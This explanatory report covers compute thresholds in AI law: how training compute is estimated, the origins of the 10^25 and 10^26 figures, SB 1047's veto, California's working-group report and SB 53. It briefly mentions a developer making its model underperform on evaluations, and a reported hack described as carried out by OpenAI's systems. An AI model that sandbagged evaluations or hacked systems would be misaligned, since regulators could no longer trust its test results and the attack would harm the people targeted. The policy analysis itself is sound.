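# The California Report on Frontier AI Policy on Compute Thresholds, and How Far SB 53 Followed It

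## What is a compute threshold, and why did California ask experts about it?

A compute threshold is a legal rule that sorts artificial intelligence (AI) models, or the companies that build them, by how much calculation went into training. If training a model takes more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations, its developer takes on heavier duties. Governments began to use such rules in 2023 to pick out the most powerful general-purpose models without first testing each one.

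In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) examined compute thresholds at the request of California's governor, Gavin Newsom. They concluded that training compute should not be the only test and, if a law uses it at all, may work best as an initial filter that is easy to apply. Three months later California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing the risks of their models. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), some duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

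### How to count a model's training compute

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. In training, computers feed it text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the prediction a little better. All of these calculations consist of multiplying and adding. A single multiplication or addition of numbers with a decimal point is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of them in training is the model's training compute.

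Outsiders who know a model's size and the amount of text behind it can estimate that total with one line of arithmetic:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To make a prediction, the computer performs about two operations per parameter for every token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. This estimate works for models that use all their parameters on every token. For "sparse" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, only the active parameters are counted.

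Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the threshold of 10^25 in European law and below the American threshold of 10^26. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes a much smaller example from the European Commission's guidelines. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the formula's result.

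Another way to count operations is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and by how long they ran. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) works through the example of a single Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres at the time. Its rated speed is 312 trillion operations per second, so it can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, training the 400-billion-parameter model would take about 19,000 of these chips ten weeks, and longer in practice, because chips rarely run at their rated speed.

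The thresholds discussed here all concern the total number of operations used to make a model, regardless of how quickly they were performed. This total is easy to confuse with operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, because the two have nearly identical abbreviations. Even specialists confuse them. An appendix to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, gives operations per second as the usual unit for compute thresholds.

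Where training ends is less settled. Developers usually refine a model after the main run, for instance by training it further on selected examples (fine-tuning). Heim and Koessler would not count this, partly because in 2024 it typically added only about 1 percent to the total. The largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, added 14 percent. The EU's legislators included both fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The choice doesn't affect which thresholds a model at 3.6 × 10^25 crosses, but it could for a model just below one.

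### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The higher figure entered American policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden issued in October 2023. Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to tell the federal government their training plans, who held the finished model's parameters and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. The Secretary of Commerce was to define which models these duties covered, and until then the threshold was 10^26 operations. Section 4.2 gives no reason for the number, and *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), a paper critical of the approach, calls it arbitrary.

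The same section set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as genomes. So the drafters did not assume that a given amount of compute meant the same danger in every kind of model. They also required owners of large computing clusters to report them, with a threshold based on speed, 10^20 operations per second, rather than total operations. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

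The order is no longer in force; Bommasani and colleagues called it "since-rescinded" in June 2025. Executive Order 14409 of 2026 instead uses classified benchmarks of a model's ability in cyber operations to determine which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The 10^26 threshold that the earlier order introduced remains in use mainly because California adopted it.

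Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also decide to place a model below the threshold in that class, and it can change the threshold. The figure is still 10^25 in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a text consolidated to July 2026. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, refers to an "initial threshold" that should change with the technology and work alongside tests of capability.

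The American threshold was ten times the European one, which made a large practical difference when the two were new. *Data-Centric AI Governance* collected outside estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.5, both leading models of their day. Like the worked example, they fall between the two thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* accordingly places 10^25 at the frontier of the field and 10^26 above it. The European rule applied to models that people were already using, whereas the American one would mostly apply to the next generation. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, and at that pace it increases tenfold in roughly twenty months.

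### SB 1047 and its two-part test

California's first attempt at a law of this kind was SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that passed both houses of the legislature in late August 2024. The text they passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", and a newly trained model had to meet two conditions at once to be one:

- training had used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and
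- that computing power cost more than $100 million, at average cloud prices when training began, as the developer reasonably assessed them.

A separate rule covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The 2024 bill used both 10^26 operations and a training cost of $100 million to set its threshold. Bommasani and colleagues mention only the cost, and list the bill as an alternative to compute thresholds. Their description makes California appear to have moved from dollars in 2024 to operations in 2025, when SB 53 kept the 10^26 figure and dropped the training cost.

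The price condition would have mattered more with time. When one dollar buys 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost $100 million. Once computing became cheaper than that, a developer could have passed 10^26 for less than $100 million, and the bill would not have covered the model. The bill gave the Government Operations Agency, a state body, responsibility for setting a new compute threshold from 2027, but the $100 million figure stayed in the statute and could change only with inflation. Even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold, the bill still would not have covered newly trained models that cost less than the statutory figure.

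The definition determined which models the bill's requirements would apply to. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to put cybersecurity protections in place, build in the ability to shut the model down completely, and adopt a written safety protocol. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. From 2026, it would have needed an outside audit every year. The bill would also have created a new state body, the Board of Frontier Models.

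### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and the choice of threshold was central to his reasons. He wrote in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a key question was whether regulation should depend on "the cost and number of computations needed to develop an AI model" or on a system's actual risks. He objected that the bill covered "only the most expensive and large-scale models". He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous.

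He also objected that, for models above the threshold, the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions," regardless of whether a model worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

The bill's text supports the objection about small models. No adjustment by the agency could have resolved it, because the dollar amount was fixed. The complaint about basic functions is only partly fair. The ban on release applied only when there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and drafting e-mails does not create such a risk. But the bill required the shutdown capability, the protocol and the audits for every covered model, whatever its use, and the definition did not exempt models that tests showed to be harmless.

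Supporters of compute thresholds already knew of both objections. Four months before the veto, Heim and Koessler accepted that some high-compute models pose little concern and that some low-compute models could be dangerous. They still thought training compute was the best available first filter, because a developer can calculate it easily and before training starts. But they argued that crossing the threshold should lead mainly to notification and closer examination. They also accepted compute as a basis for precautionary safeguards, provided that regulators could later lift any that proved unnecessary. By that standard, SB 1047 attached requirements to its threshold that were too heavy. A bill with the same threshold and lighter requirements would have been less open to Newsom's objection about large models in harmless uses, but just as open to his objection about small models.

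Newsom vetoed the bill, but he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before regulating AI, and he accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. He objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Whether the veto was the right decision is disputed. In September 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the narrower law Newsom later signed had not covered a hack by OpenAI's systems, and that Wiener considered this a mistake.

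### The working group

On the day of the veto the governor also named the people who were to supply the missing analysis. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) introduced three academics, who became the co-leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models:

- Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and co-director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence;
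- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the California Supreme Court;
- Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of the College of Computing, Data Science, and Society at the University of California, Berkeley.

The experts were to look beyond thresholds and assess what the most advanced models could do, where the technology was heading and what guardrails would be workable. In December 2024, the *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024) scheduled a draft for the first quarter of 2025 and a final version by summer. The draft came out on schedule on 18 March 2025 and was open for comment. The California Governor's Office's *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025) encouraged academics, experts and other stakeholders to respond. Of the more than 60 submissions, at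 least a quarter each came from universities, industry and civil society. The final version followed on 17 June, also on schedule.

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment were the report's lead writers. All 23 authors acted in their own capacity, not for their institutions. Singer later led the writing of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study on how to put SB 53 into practice. *Trust but Verify* traces the law's basic approach to the report and points to similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

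The report discusses whom a law should cover in the fifth of its six sections, after sections on evidence, transparency and incident reporting. Bommasani and colleagues state that their work "does not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation", and they offer principles for officials to consider. Even so, by July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for members about to vote on Wiener's new bill, described the bill as an attempt to implement the working group's recommendations. When Newsom signed it, the group's co-leads praised its move towards transparency in a joint comment, published in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), but did not mention its compute threshold.

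## How does the report say a threshold should be chosen?

Bommasani and colleagues treat the compute threshold as one way to solve an old problem in regulation, which is deciding which companies should have which duties. They start from the principle of proportionality, which holds that a company's legal duties should match the risk its activity creates and should not be so heavy that the company cannot comply or stops innovating. The United States and 29 other governments had already committed to consider this approach in the Bletchley Declaration, which they signed at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023.

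A threshold makes regulation proportionate by comparing a quantity with a fixed value. Some thresholds are meant to spare small organisations. A business with less than $500,000 in yearly gross revenue, for example, falls below the enterprise threshold of the Fair Labor Standards Act and need not keep the records the Act requires of larger ones. Other thresholds are meant to focus attention on a few organisations. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets count as "systemically important", and the Federal Reserve watches them more closely.

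Bommasani and colleagues admit that every threshold is imperfect. Most risks rise gradually, but a threshold is a sharp line. A bank with $251 billion in assets is hardly more dangerous than one with $249 billion, yet only the larger bank gets the extra scrutiny. Moving the threshold does not help, because some bank will always be just below it. A threshold must also be based on something regulators can count, which is rarely the risk itself. Lawmakers have some control over this second problem, since some countable things track a risk much better than others.

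### Four things a law could measure

The report sorts the candidates into four kinds and gives an example of each from another field:

- Developer-level thresholds measure the company, for instance by its number of employees. Federal workplace safety rules partly exempt businesses with at most 10 employees from keeping logs of injuries and illnesses.
- Cost-level thresholds measure what went into building the model, such as money, data or computation. Training compute belongs to this kind. The Clean Air Act requires permits for facilities that emit, or could emit, 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year in certain industries, such as chemical plants, and 250 tons in all others.
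- Model-level thresholds measure the finished model, for instance by its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. American law limits lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million, and laboratories test for it.
- Impact-level thresholds measure what happens after release, for instance how many businesses use the model. The EU's Digital Services Act puts stricter rules on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

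Of these analogies, the workplace and platform rules are the closest to what an AI law would do, since both give some organisations heavier duties than others. Air pollution is a weaker match, because the tons emitted are close to the harm that the Clean Air Act exists to prevent, whereas computation is not harmful in itself. The two are similar mainly because a company can work out a plant's potential emissions in advance, and a developer can do the same for a model's training compute. The lead limit is a ceiling on what anyone may sell, whereas an AI threshold determines which developers get more scrutiny.

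Bommasani and colleagues say that in measuring a model's impact, the type of use matters as well as the number of users. They name employment, education, housing, health and criminal justice as areas where a model can affect people's chances in life. A model that a few agencies use to allocate housing may deserve more attention than one that millions of people use to write birthday greetings.

One of the report's lead writers had assessed the same four kinds of threshold in an earlier essay, *Drawing Lines* (Bommasani, 2023). He judged each by its desirability, meaning how well it fits the reasons for regulating, and by its feasibility. He concluded that demonstrated impact was the best basis for deciding who deserves more scrutiny, although nobody yet had a good way to track it. The 2025 report keeps both criteria but doesn't name one kind as best overall, since the best choice depends on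 what the law is for.

### Matching the measure to the aim

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers start with the law's purpose and choose the measure that most directly reflects it. If the purpose is to encourage young companies, the law can exempt small businesses by headcount or revenue. If it is to discourage the misuse of dangerous capabilities, tests for those capabilities may be the right measure. If lawmakers worry about large-scale disruption or harm as people adopt a technology, measuring its impact may be best.

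None of these examples leads to training compute. The report ties cost-level thresholds to a different aim, singling out models that take a lot of capital to build, out of concern about barriers to competition. In a safety law, then, compute is always a proxy. Policymakers have used it to stand for greater capabilities, a greater risk of misuse, greater harm after release, or some mixture of these. A very capable model may have no downstream impact if its developer never releases it, while a weaker one may reach millions of people. A legislature that followed the report's rule would have to decide which of these concerns its compute threshold represents.

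Among cost-level thresholds, the working group preferred compute because dataset size and spending are harder to compare across developers. Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, left out the restriction to cost-level thresholds in its summary and wrote that compute thresholds may be the "most attractive option" for policymakers. Readers could wrongly conclude that the working group preferred compute to all the alternatives.

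The rule is harder to apply when a law has several aims. A legislature that wants to prevent catastrophes and also protect start-ups may need a separate measure for each. Bommasani and colleagues agree with earlier researchers that a single metric is not enough. They point to the EU AI Act, which lets the regulator consider criteria other than its compute threshold, including test results, the number of parameters and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to a risky model that meets no numerical threshold.

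Participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) also generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose. One might be used to decide whether a system needs closer examination, and another to decide whether its developer must add safeguards or pause development. This agreement doesn't show that laws with several thresholds work better, and each additional measure gives companies and regulators more to calculate and dispute. Bommasani himself advised against designing complex tiers in 2023, though he saw promise in combining measures.

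### Three practical tests

A measure can suit the aim of a law and still be unusable. Bommasani and colleagues therefore add three practical considerations.

Determination time is when someone can first know the quantity. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, because it needs the figure for its own budget. Risk evaluation results are available only once the model exists, and evidence of impact only after release. This limits the duties that a law can attach to each measure. If a law requires careful records of training data from every developer whose model has more than a million users, a developer whose model reaches that number six months after release learns of the duty long after training has ended. A duty to report accidents could sensibly begin at that point, so the same threshold may suit one duty and not another. Early knowledge also gives companies time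 to prepare.

Measurability covers both how hard a quantity is to measure and whether people agree on how to measure it. If they don't agree, a law can stall while the parties argue about the method. Even compute, which is comparatively easy to measure, has left some room for argument, such as over whether to include fine-tuning.

External verifiability means that someone outside the company can check the figure. To support this test, Bommasani and colleagues cite a cautionary example, a New York City law on hiring software that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them.

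### The New York hiring law

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants or choose whom to promote. They must commission a yearly independent audit for racial and gender bias, publish the results and notify candidates. But the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different obligations, and an outsider cannot see how much weight each gives to a score.

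*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports on the first months. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched for the required documents from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit. The researchers also wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

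These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may have used no such tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition or held back an unfavourable audit. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell an exempt company from one that is disobeying the law. Bommasani and colleagues warn that "widespread null compliance" can make a policy fail. The term does not imply widespread evasion, because the study established only that outsiders could not tell whether employers were complying.

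Later findings fit the warning, but they also point to weak enforcement as another cause. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for every public audit under the law as of early November 2024 and found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. With a clearer definition, outsiders would have known which employers the law covered, but that would not have fixed the enforcement.

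The lesson applies only partly to compute. New York's employers had to interpret a phrase about their own decision-making, and a threshold of 10^26 operations leaves much less to interpretation. But the developer still calculates the total, using figures that others cannot see. If a developer files nothing, the public may not know whether its model is below the threshold or the developer is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues would have New York cover every tool that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Coverage would then depend on what the software does, and employers would no longer decide whether the law applies to them.

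### How the four kinds compare

The table applies the practical tests to each kind of threshold. Cells marked "Report" give the judgement of Bommasani and colleagues. They gave no judgement for the cells marked "Inferred", so those entries are based on what companies ordinarily record and on the nature of each measure.

| Kind of threshold | Determination time | Measurability | External verifiability |
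|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-level (headcount, revenue) | Inferred: known before training | Inferred: easy, since companies already keep these figures | Inferred: good, through payroll, tax and accounting records |
| Cost-level (training compute) | Report: developers can estimate it before training | Report: fairly authoritative methods exist, though new training techniques complicate the count | Report: possible for those who run or monitor the computing facilities |
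| Model-level (risk evaluations) | Report: only after development | Report: unsettled which evaluations deserve trust | Report: outsiders may be able to repeat the evaluation |
| Impact-level (users, types of use) | Report: only after release | Report: developers may lack the data, above all for open models | Inferred: needs access to usage records, and harder still for open models |

Measures more closely tied to actual harm tend to become available later. The first is compute, which is a weak guide to what a model will do in the world, and the last is impact, which is the best guide.

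The report describes the verifiability of compute in two different ways. Bommasani and colleagues list among compute's strengths that outsiders may be able to verify it. A few paragraphs earlier, though, they use compute as an example of something difficult to verify. They say others may be able to repeat a risk evaluation, "whereas training compute may require the ability to monitor the compute resources developers use". Heim and Koessler, whom the report cites on compute's strengths, rank the two the other way round, rating the external verifiability of compute as high and that of capability evaluations as medium.

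Both statements in the report can be true, because they depend on who has access to what. When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can check how much computing it used without seeing the model's design or training data. Heim and Koessler rely on this arrangement. A developer that trains in its own data centre has no such provider, so a regulator would need inspections or reliable records. Evaluations also depend on access. Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model, but testing a closed one properly may require the developer's cooperation, and Heim and Koessler warn that a company could arrange for its model to underperform. A legislature that wants a verifiable compute threshold would have to give someone the right to see the usage records, because otherwise the threshold would depend largely on what developers report.

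### The case against headcount

Developer-level thresholds do well on all three practical tests, yet Bommasani and colleagues call generic ones "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape". They object that a company's size indicates too little about the risk of its models. Small organisations can build influential and potentially dangerous models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by a conventional measure such as headcount. A threshold based on size could also cover huge companies in other industries that are only trying out AI, because a figure for the whole business does not separate its AI work from everything else. For instance, a threshold of 10,000 employees could cover a supermarket chain that is testing a model for stock control but miss a much smaller frontier laboratory.

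In 2023 Bommasani had put it more bluntly: "We firmly reject developer properties." The report cautions only against customary business measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, which leaves room for measures designed for it, such as a company's spending on AI development. The objection also depends partly on the market. If the leading AI developers become large by every ordinary measure, a size threshold will no longer miss them, but it will still cover the supermarket chain.

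The report's own example of exempting small businesses to encourage start-ups is compatible with this advice if a law uses another measure to identify risky models and uses company size only to decide who can bear the heavier duties. SB 53 does this by combining a compute threshold with a revenue test. The supermarket chain stays outside the law unless it trains a frontier model, but a small developer that trains one is exempt from the heavier duties, however dangerous the model is.

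## What does training compute measure well, and what does it miss?

Training compute is by far the most common basis for thresholds in AI policy. The three strengths that Bommasani and colleagues see in it match their practical tests: fairly authoritative counting methods, an early estimate and the possibility of an outside check. They also list five weaknesses:

- Models for different kinds of material, such as text and images, use very different amounts of compute.
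- Algorithms grow more efficient, so the same number of operations buys more ability each year.
- Compute predicts risk poorly, because it takes no account of how companies distribute a model or how people use it.
- Developers are moving computation from training to inference, the work a finished model does each time it answers.
- Distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, complicates the count. So does synthetic data, which models generate for use in training.

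The working group sharpened this critique after public comments on its March draft, adding the remarks on efficiency and distillation.

### How reliable is the count?

The report cites two guides to counting training compute, one academic and one from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. The Forum's *Issue Brief* recommends counting every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers involved. It also recommends that developers leave out calculations repeated only to save memory and the training of versions they later discard. Developers may ignore small items that together change the total by less than 5 percent.

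The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count training compute under the EU AI Act. They match the industry brief on precision and on repeated calculations, but they allow a much larger error. The Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure, partly because developers may have to estimate before training is complete. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, and the top of that range exceeds the European threshold. Such counting errors matter only for models close to the threshold, and they are minor compared with the weaknesses listed in the report, which can shift the result by a factor of ten or a hundred.

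Training compute has the advantage of being known early, but the early figure is only what the developer plans to use. In a study of the EU threshold for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to the main training run. Later stages of training can still add to the total, and these stages have become larger since 2024.

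External checking is the least developed of the three strengths. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and finds that none of them can confirm that a company has disclosed all its training runs or has an independent technical way to verify a reported figure. As first steps, Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could compare an estimate based on chips and running time with one based on the model's size and data, since a false figure would have to fit both. It could also monitor large computing clusters and protect whistleblowers.

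### How well compute tracks ability

The three strengths of training compute that the report lists are all practical. Erben and colleagues put a different advantage first, that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Without that link, there would be little reason to count operations.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the best recent test of how well training compute predicts a model's capability. It estimates the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and compares each estimate with the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It then separates the effect of compute from the effects of field-wide progress, methods particular to one developer, and features of the individual model.

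Among the best models, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance, because the top model's training compute grew almost 5,000-fold over the period and outweighed everything else. Across all 809 models, however, compute explained only 32 percent of the variation. Even within one company, and after allowing for release dates, some models turned compute into test scores about 40 times more efficiently than others. On a test of difficult mathematics, the gap was 186-fold.

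Compute was therefore a good way to find the leading models in those years but a poor way to rank the rest. Lawmakers could rely on it with some confidence to cover the frontier, but not to cover every model above a certain level of ability.

### Different kinds of model

A language model needs many parameters and a lot of training text because it must learn facts and skills from almost every subject. A model that generates images or analyses genomes can be very good at that one task with far fewer parameters and much less data.

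One of the Commission's worked examples is an image generator with a billion parameters, whose developer used 200,000 hours of chip time. If each chip can perform 300 trillion operations per second and runs at half that speed, the total is about 10^23 operations. Another example, a language model of the same size, took 6.5 × 10^23. Both models are small. The largest language models use hundreds of times more compute than either, and few developers of specialised models have reason to use that much.

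So a given number of operations means different things in different fields. Biden's executive order allowed for this by setting a much lower threshold for biological models. The EU instead limits which models count as general-purpose. According to the European Commission, a model must have used more than 10^23 operations in training and be able to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. A model that only predicted protein structures would not qualify, however much compute its training took.

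Both solutions require lawmakers to sort models by type, which is becoming harder. Google's Gemini 2.0 could take in text, code, images, audio and video, and produce several of them. The executive order's test, which depended on a model's main training data, works for a genome model but works less well for a general model that was also trained on a large amount of biology data.

### Growing efficiency

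Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations, for example by choosing better training data or improving the design of the model. Suppose that a certain level of ability requires C operations today and that the requirement halves every T months. After t months it is:

C × 2^(−t/T)

The newest published rate comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, who pools four estimates and arrives at 0.92 log points a year. That means efficiency multiplies by e^0.92, or about 2.5, each year, so T is about nine months. For a model that needs 10^26 operations today, the requirement after two years would be:

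10^26 × 2^(−24/9) ≈ 1.6 × 10^25

A developer could then match today's model with about a sixth of the compute, which would be well below the American threshold but still above the European one.

This rate needs care because Tadepalli was mainly interested in the cost of running models. The most emphasised of the four estimates tracks how much inference compute a model needs to reach a fixed score on a science test, while the other three concern training. Most estimates for training alone put progress at the same rate or faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that puts the gain at two to six times a year. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, Anson Ho gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. At the high end, the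 Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the training compute required halves every two months.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Halving time | Compute needed after two years to match a model at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 9 months | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2× to 6× | 12 to 4.6 months | 2.5 × 10^25 to 2.8 × 10^24 |
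| Epoch AI | 10× | 3.6 months | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| MIRI | 60× | 2 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The results in the last column differ by a factor of almost 900. One reason is that researchers often have only a handful of suitable models to compare. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treating this difference as a month of progress would imply a fivefold efficiency gain per month, or more than 200 million-fold per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that careless use of its method would produce this figure.

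Data from Mertens and colleagues allow a more solid comparison, though at a low level of ability. In early 2023, the smallest model from a major developer that scored 15 percent on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing, took about 10^23.1 operations to train. About two years later, 10^21.4 operations were enough, a 50-fold reduction. With small developers included, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold. Progress shared by the whole field contributed a factor of only 7.5 over the same period, and much of the rest came from methods that particular companies kept private. A regulator who wants to know how soon someone could train an equally capable model with less compute than a threshold should therefore look at the most efficient developers, since the average one will take longer.

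Another problem is that the formula assumes T is the same for models of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that large models gain much more from some improvements than small ones do. An earlier study had estimated ten years of progress at 22,000-fold, but for very small models, at around 10^16 operations, the gain may have been only 20-fold. Most of the progress came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older design grows with scale. If this holds at the frontier, the compute needed for a given ability will fall more slowly as it gets smaller, and the figures in the table's last column are too low. But the experiments used less than 10^18 operations each, and Epoch AI points out that extrapolating the results to 10^23 takes a good deal of faith. It seems safer to conclude that the requirement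 falls from 10^26 operations to a quarter of that in two years, even at the slowest rate in the table, than to rely on any single value of T.

### Release and use

Training compute is fixed before a developer decides whether and how to release a model, so it doesn't reflect that decision, which has a large effect on the risk. The developer may keep the model private, as Google did with Gopher. It may sell access through its own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, or let anyone download the parameters, as Meta did with Llama 3.3. In the last case, the developer can't withdraw the model or see what people do with it.

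A model's training compute also stays the same when a bank or a welfare office starts to rely on the model, so compute would not measure that reliance even if it predicted ability perfectly.

The tools around a model also affect what it can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with authors from Google DeepMind, gives the example of Claude Code, which lets Anthropic's Claude models use programming tools and outside data. This makes Claude a far more capable programmer without further training. A company or its customers can add such tools months after a model's release.

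Defenders of compute thresholds can argue that they are meant to identify models capable of causing harm, not to measure the harm itself. That is a fair argument for catastrophic misuse, where one capable model may be enough to cause the harm. It is weaker for harms that depend on wide adoption, such as biased decisions about jobs or housing, which a less capable model can cause if enough employers and agencies use it.

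### From training to inference

Using more computation to answer a question can improve the result without changing the model's training compute. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 400 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it first writes 49,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs fifty times as many. A user can also ask for a hundred attempts and keep the best.

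Models need some training to make good use of the extra time, so developers give them problems with checkable solutions and reward the attempts that succeed. This reasoning training counts towards the total, but it has improved models a lot with few operations. OpenAI's o1, probably built on GPT-4o, scored 77 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions and 95 percent on hard mathematics problems, compared with 48 and 50 percent for GPT-4o. Part of the gain came from longer reasoning at the time of use. Epoch AI and its co-authors estimate that the additional training took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's main training run, and they think that using the same amount for additional ordinary training would have made almost no difference.

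Reasoning training similarly raised DeepSeek's R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition from 10 percent to 71 percent, using about a fifth as much compute as the model's original training.

These cases weaken the link that Mertens and colleagues found at the frontier. The best model in their data was GPT-4.5. Its successor, GPT-5, used less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because OpenAI trained a smaller model and focused on the later stages of its training. A law that relied on compute alone would have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6, so GPT-5 may have been an exception. In 2025 the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while compute for the main training run was growing four- or fivefold a year. If reasoning training comes to make up most of the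 total, the count will include more of what makes models capable, but the same number of operations will not mean what it did in 2023.

Training compute would still miss the reasoning a model does when it is used. *Beyond Training* (2026) raises the possibility that an ability which takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. The actual reduction surely varies by task. Extra attempts help most where someone can check the answers, as in mathematics or programming. The EU AI Act's threshold does not count inference compute.

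*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any measure of performance should include inference, and cites a ratio of about four inference operations for every training operation. That ratio is weak evidence of a model's ability, since it also rises when more people use the same model. It is also unclear how much inference to add to a model's total, because a student with a free account and a government with its own data centre may run the same model for very different lengths of time. Neither amount is known when training begins, so counting inference would give up the early estimate that made compute attractive.

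### Distillation and synthetic data

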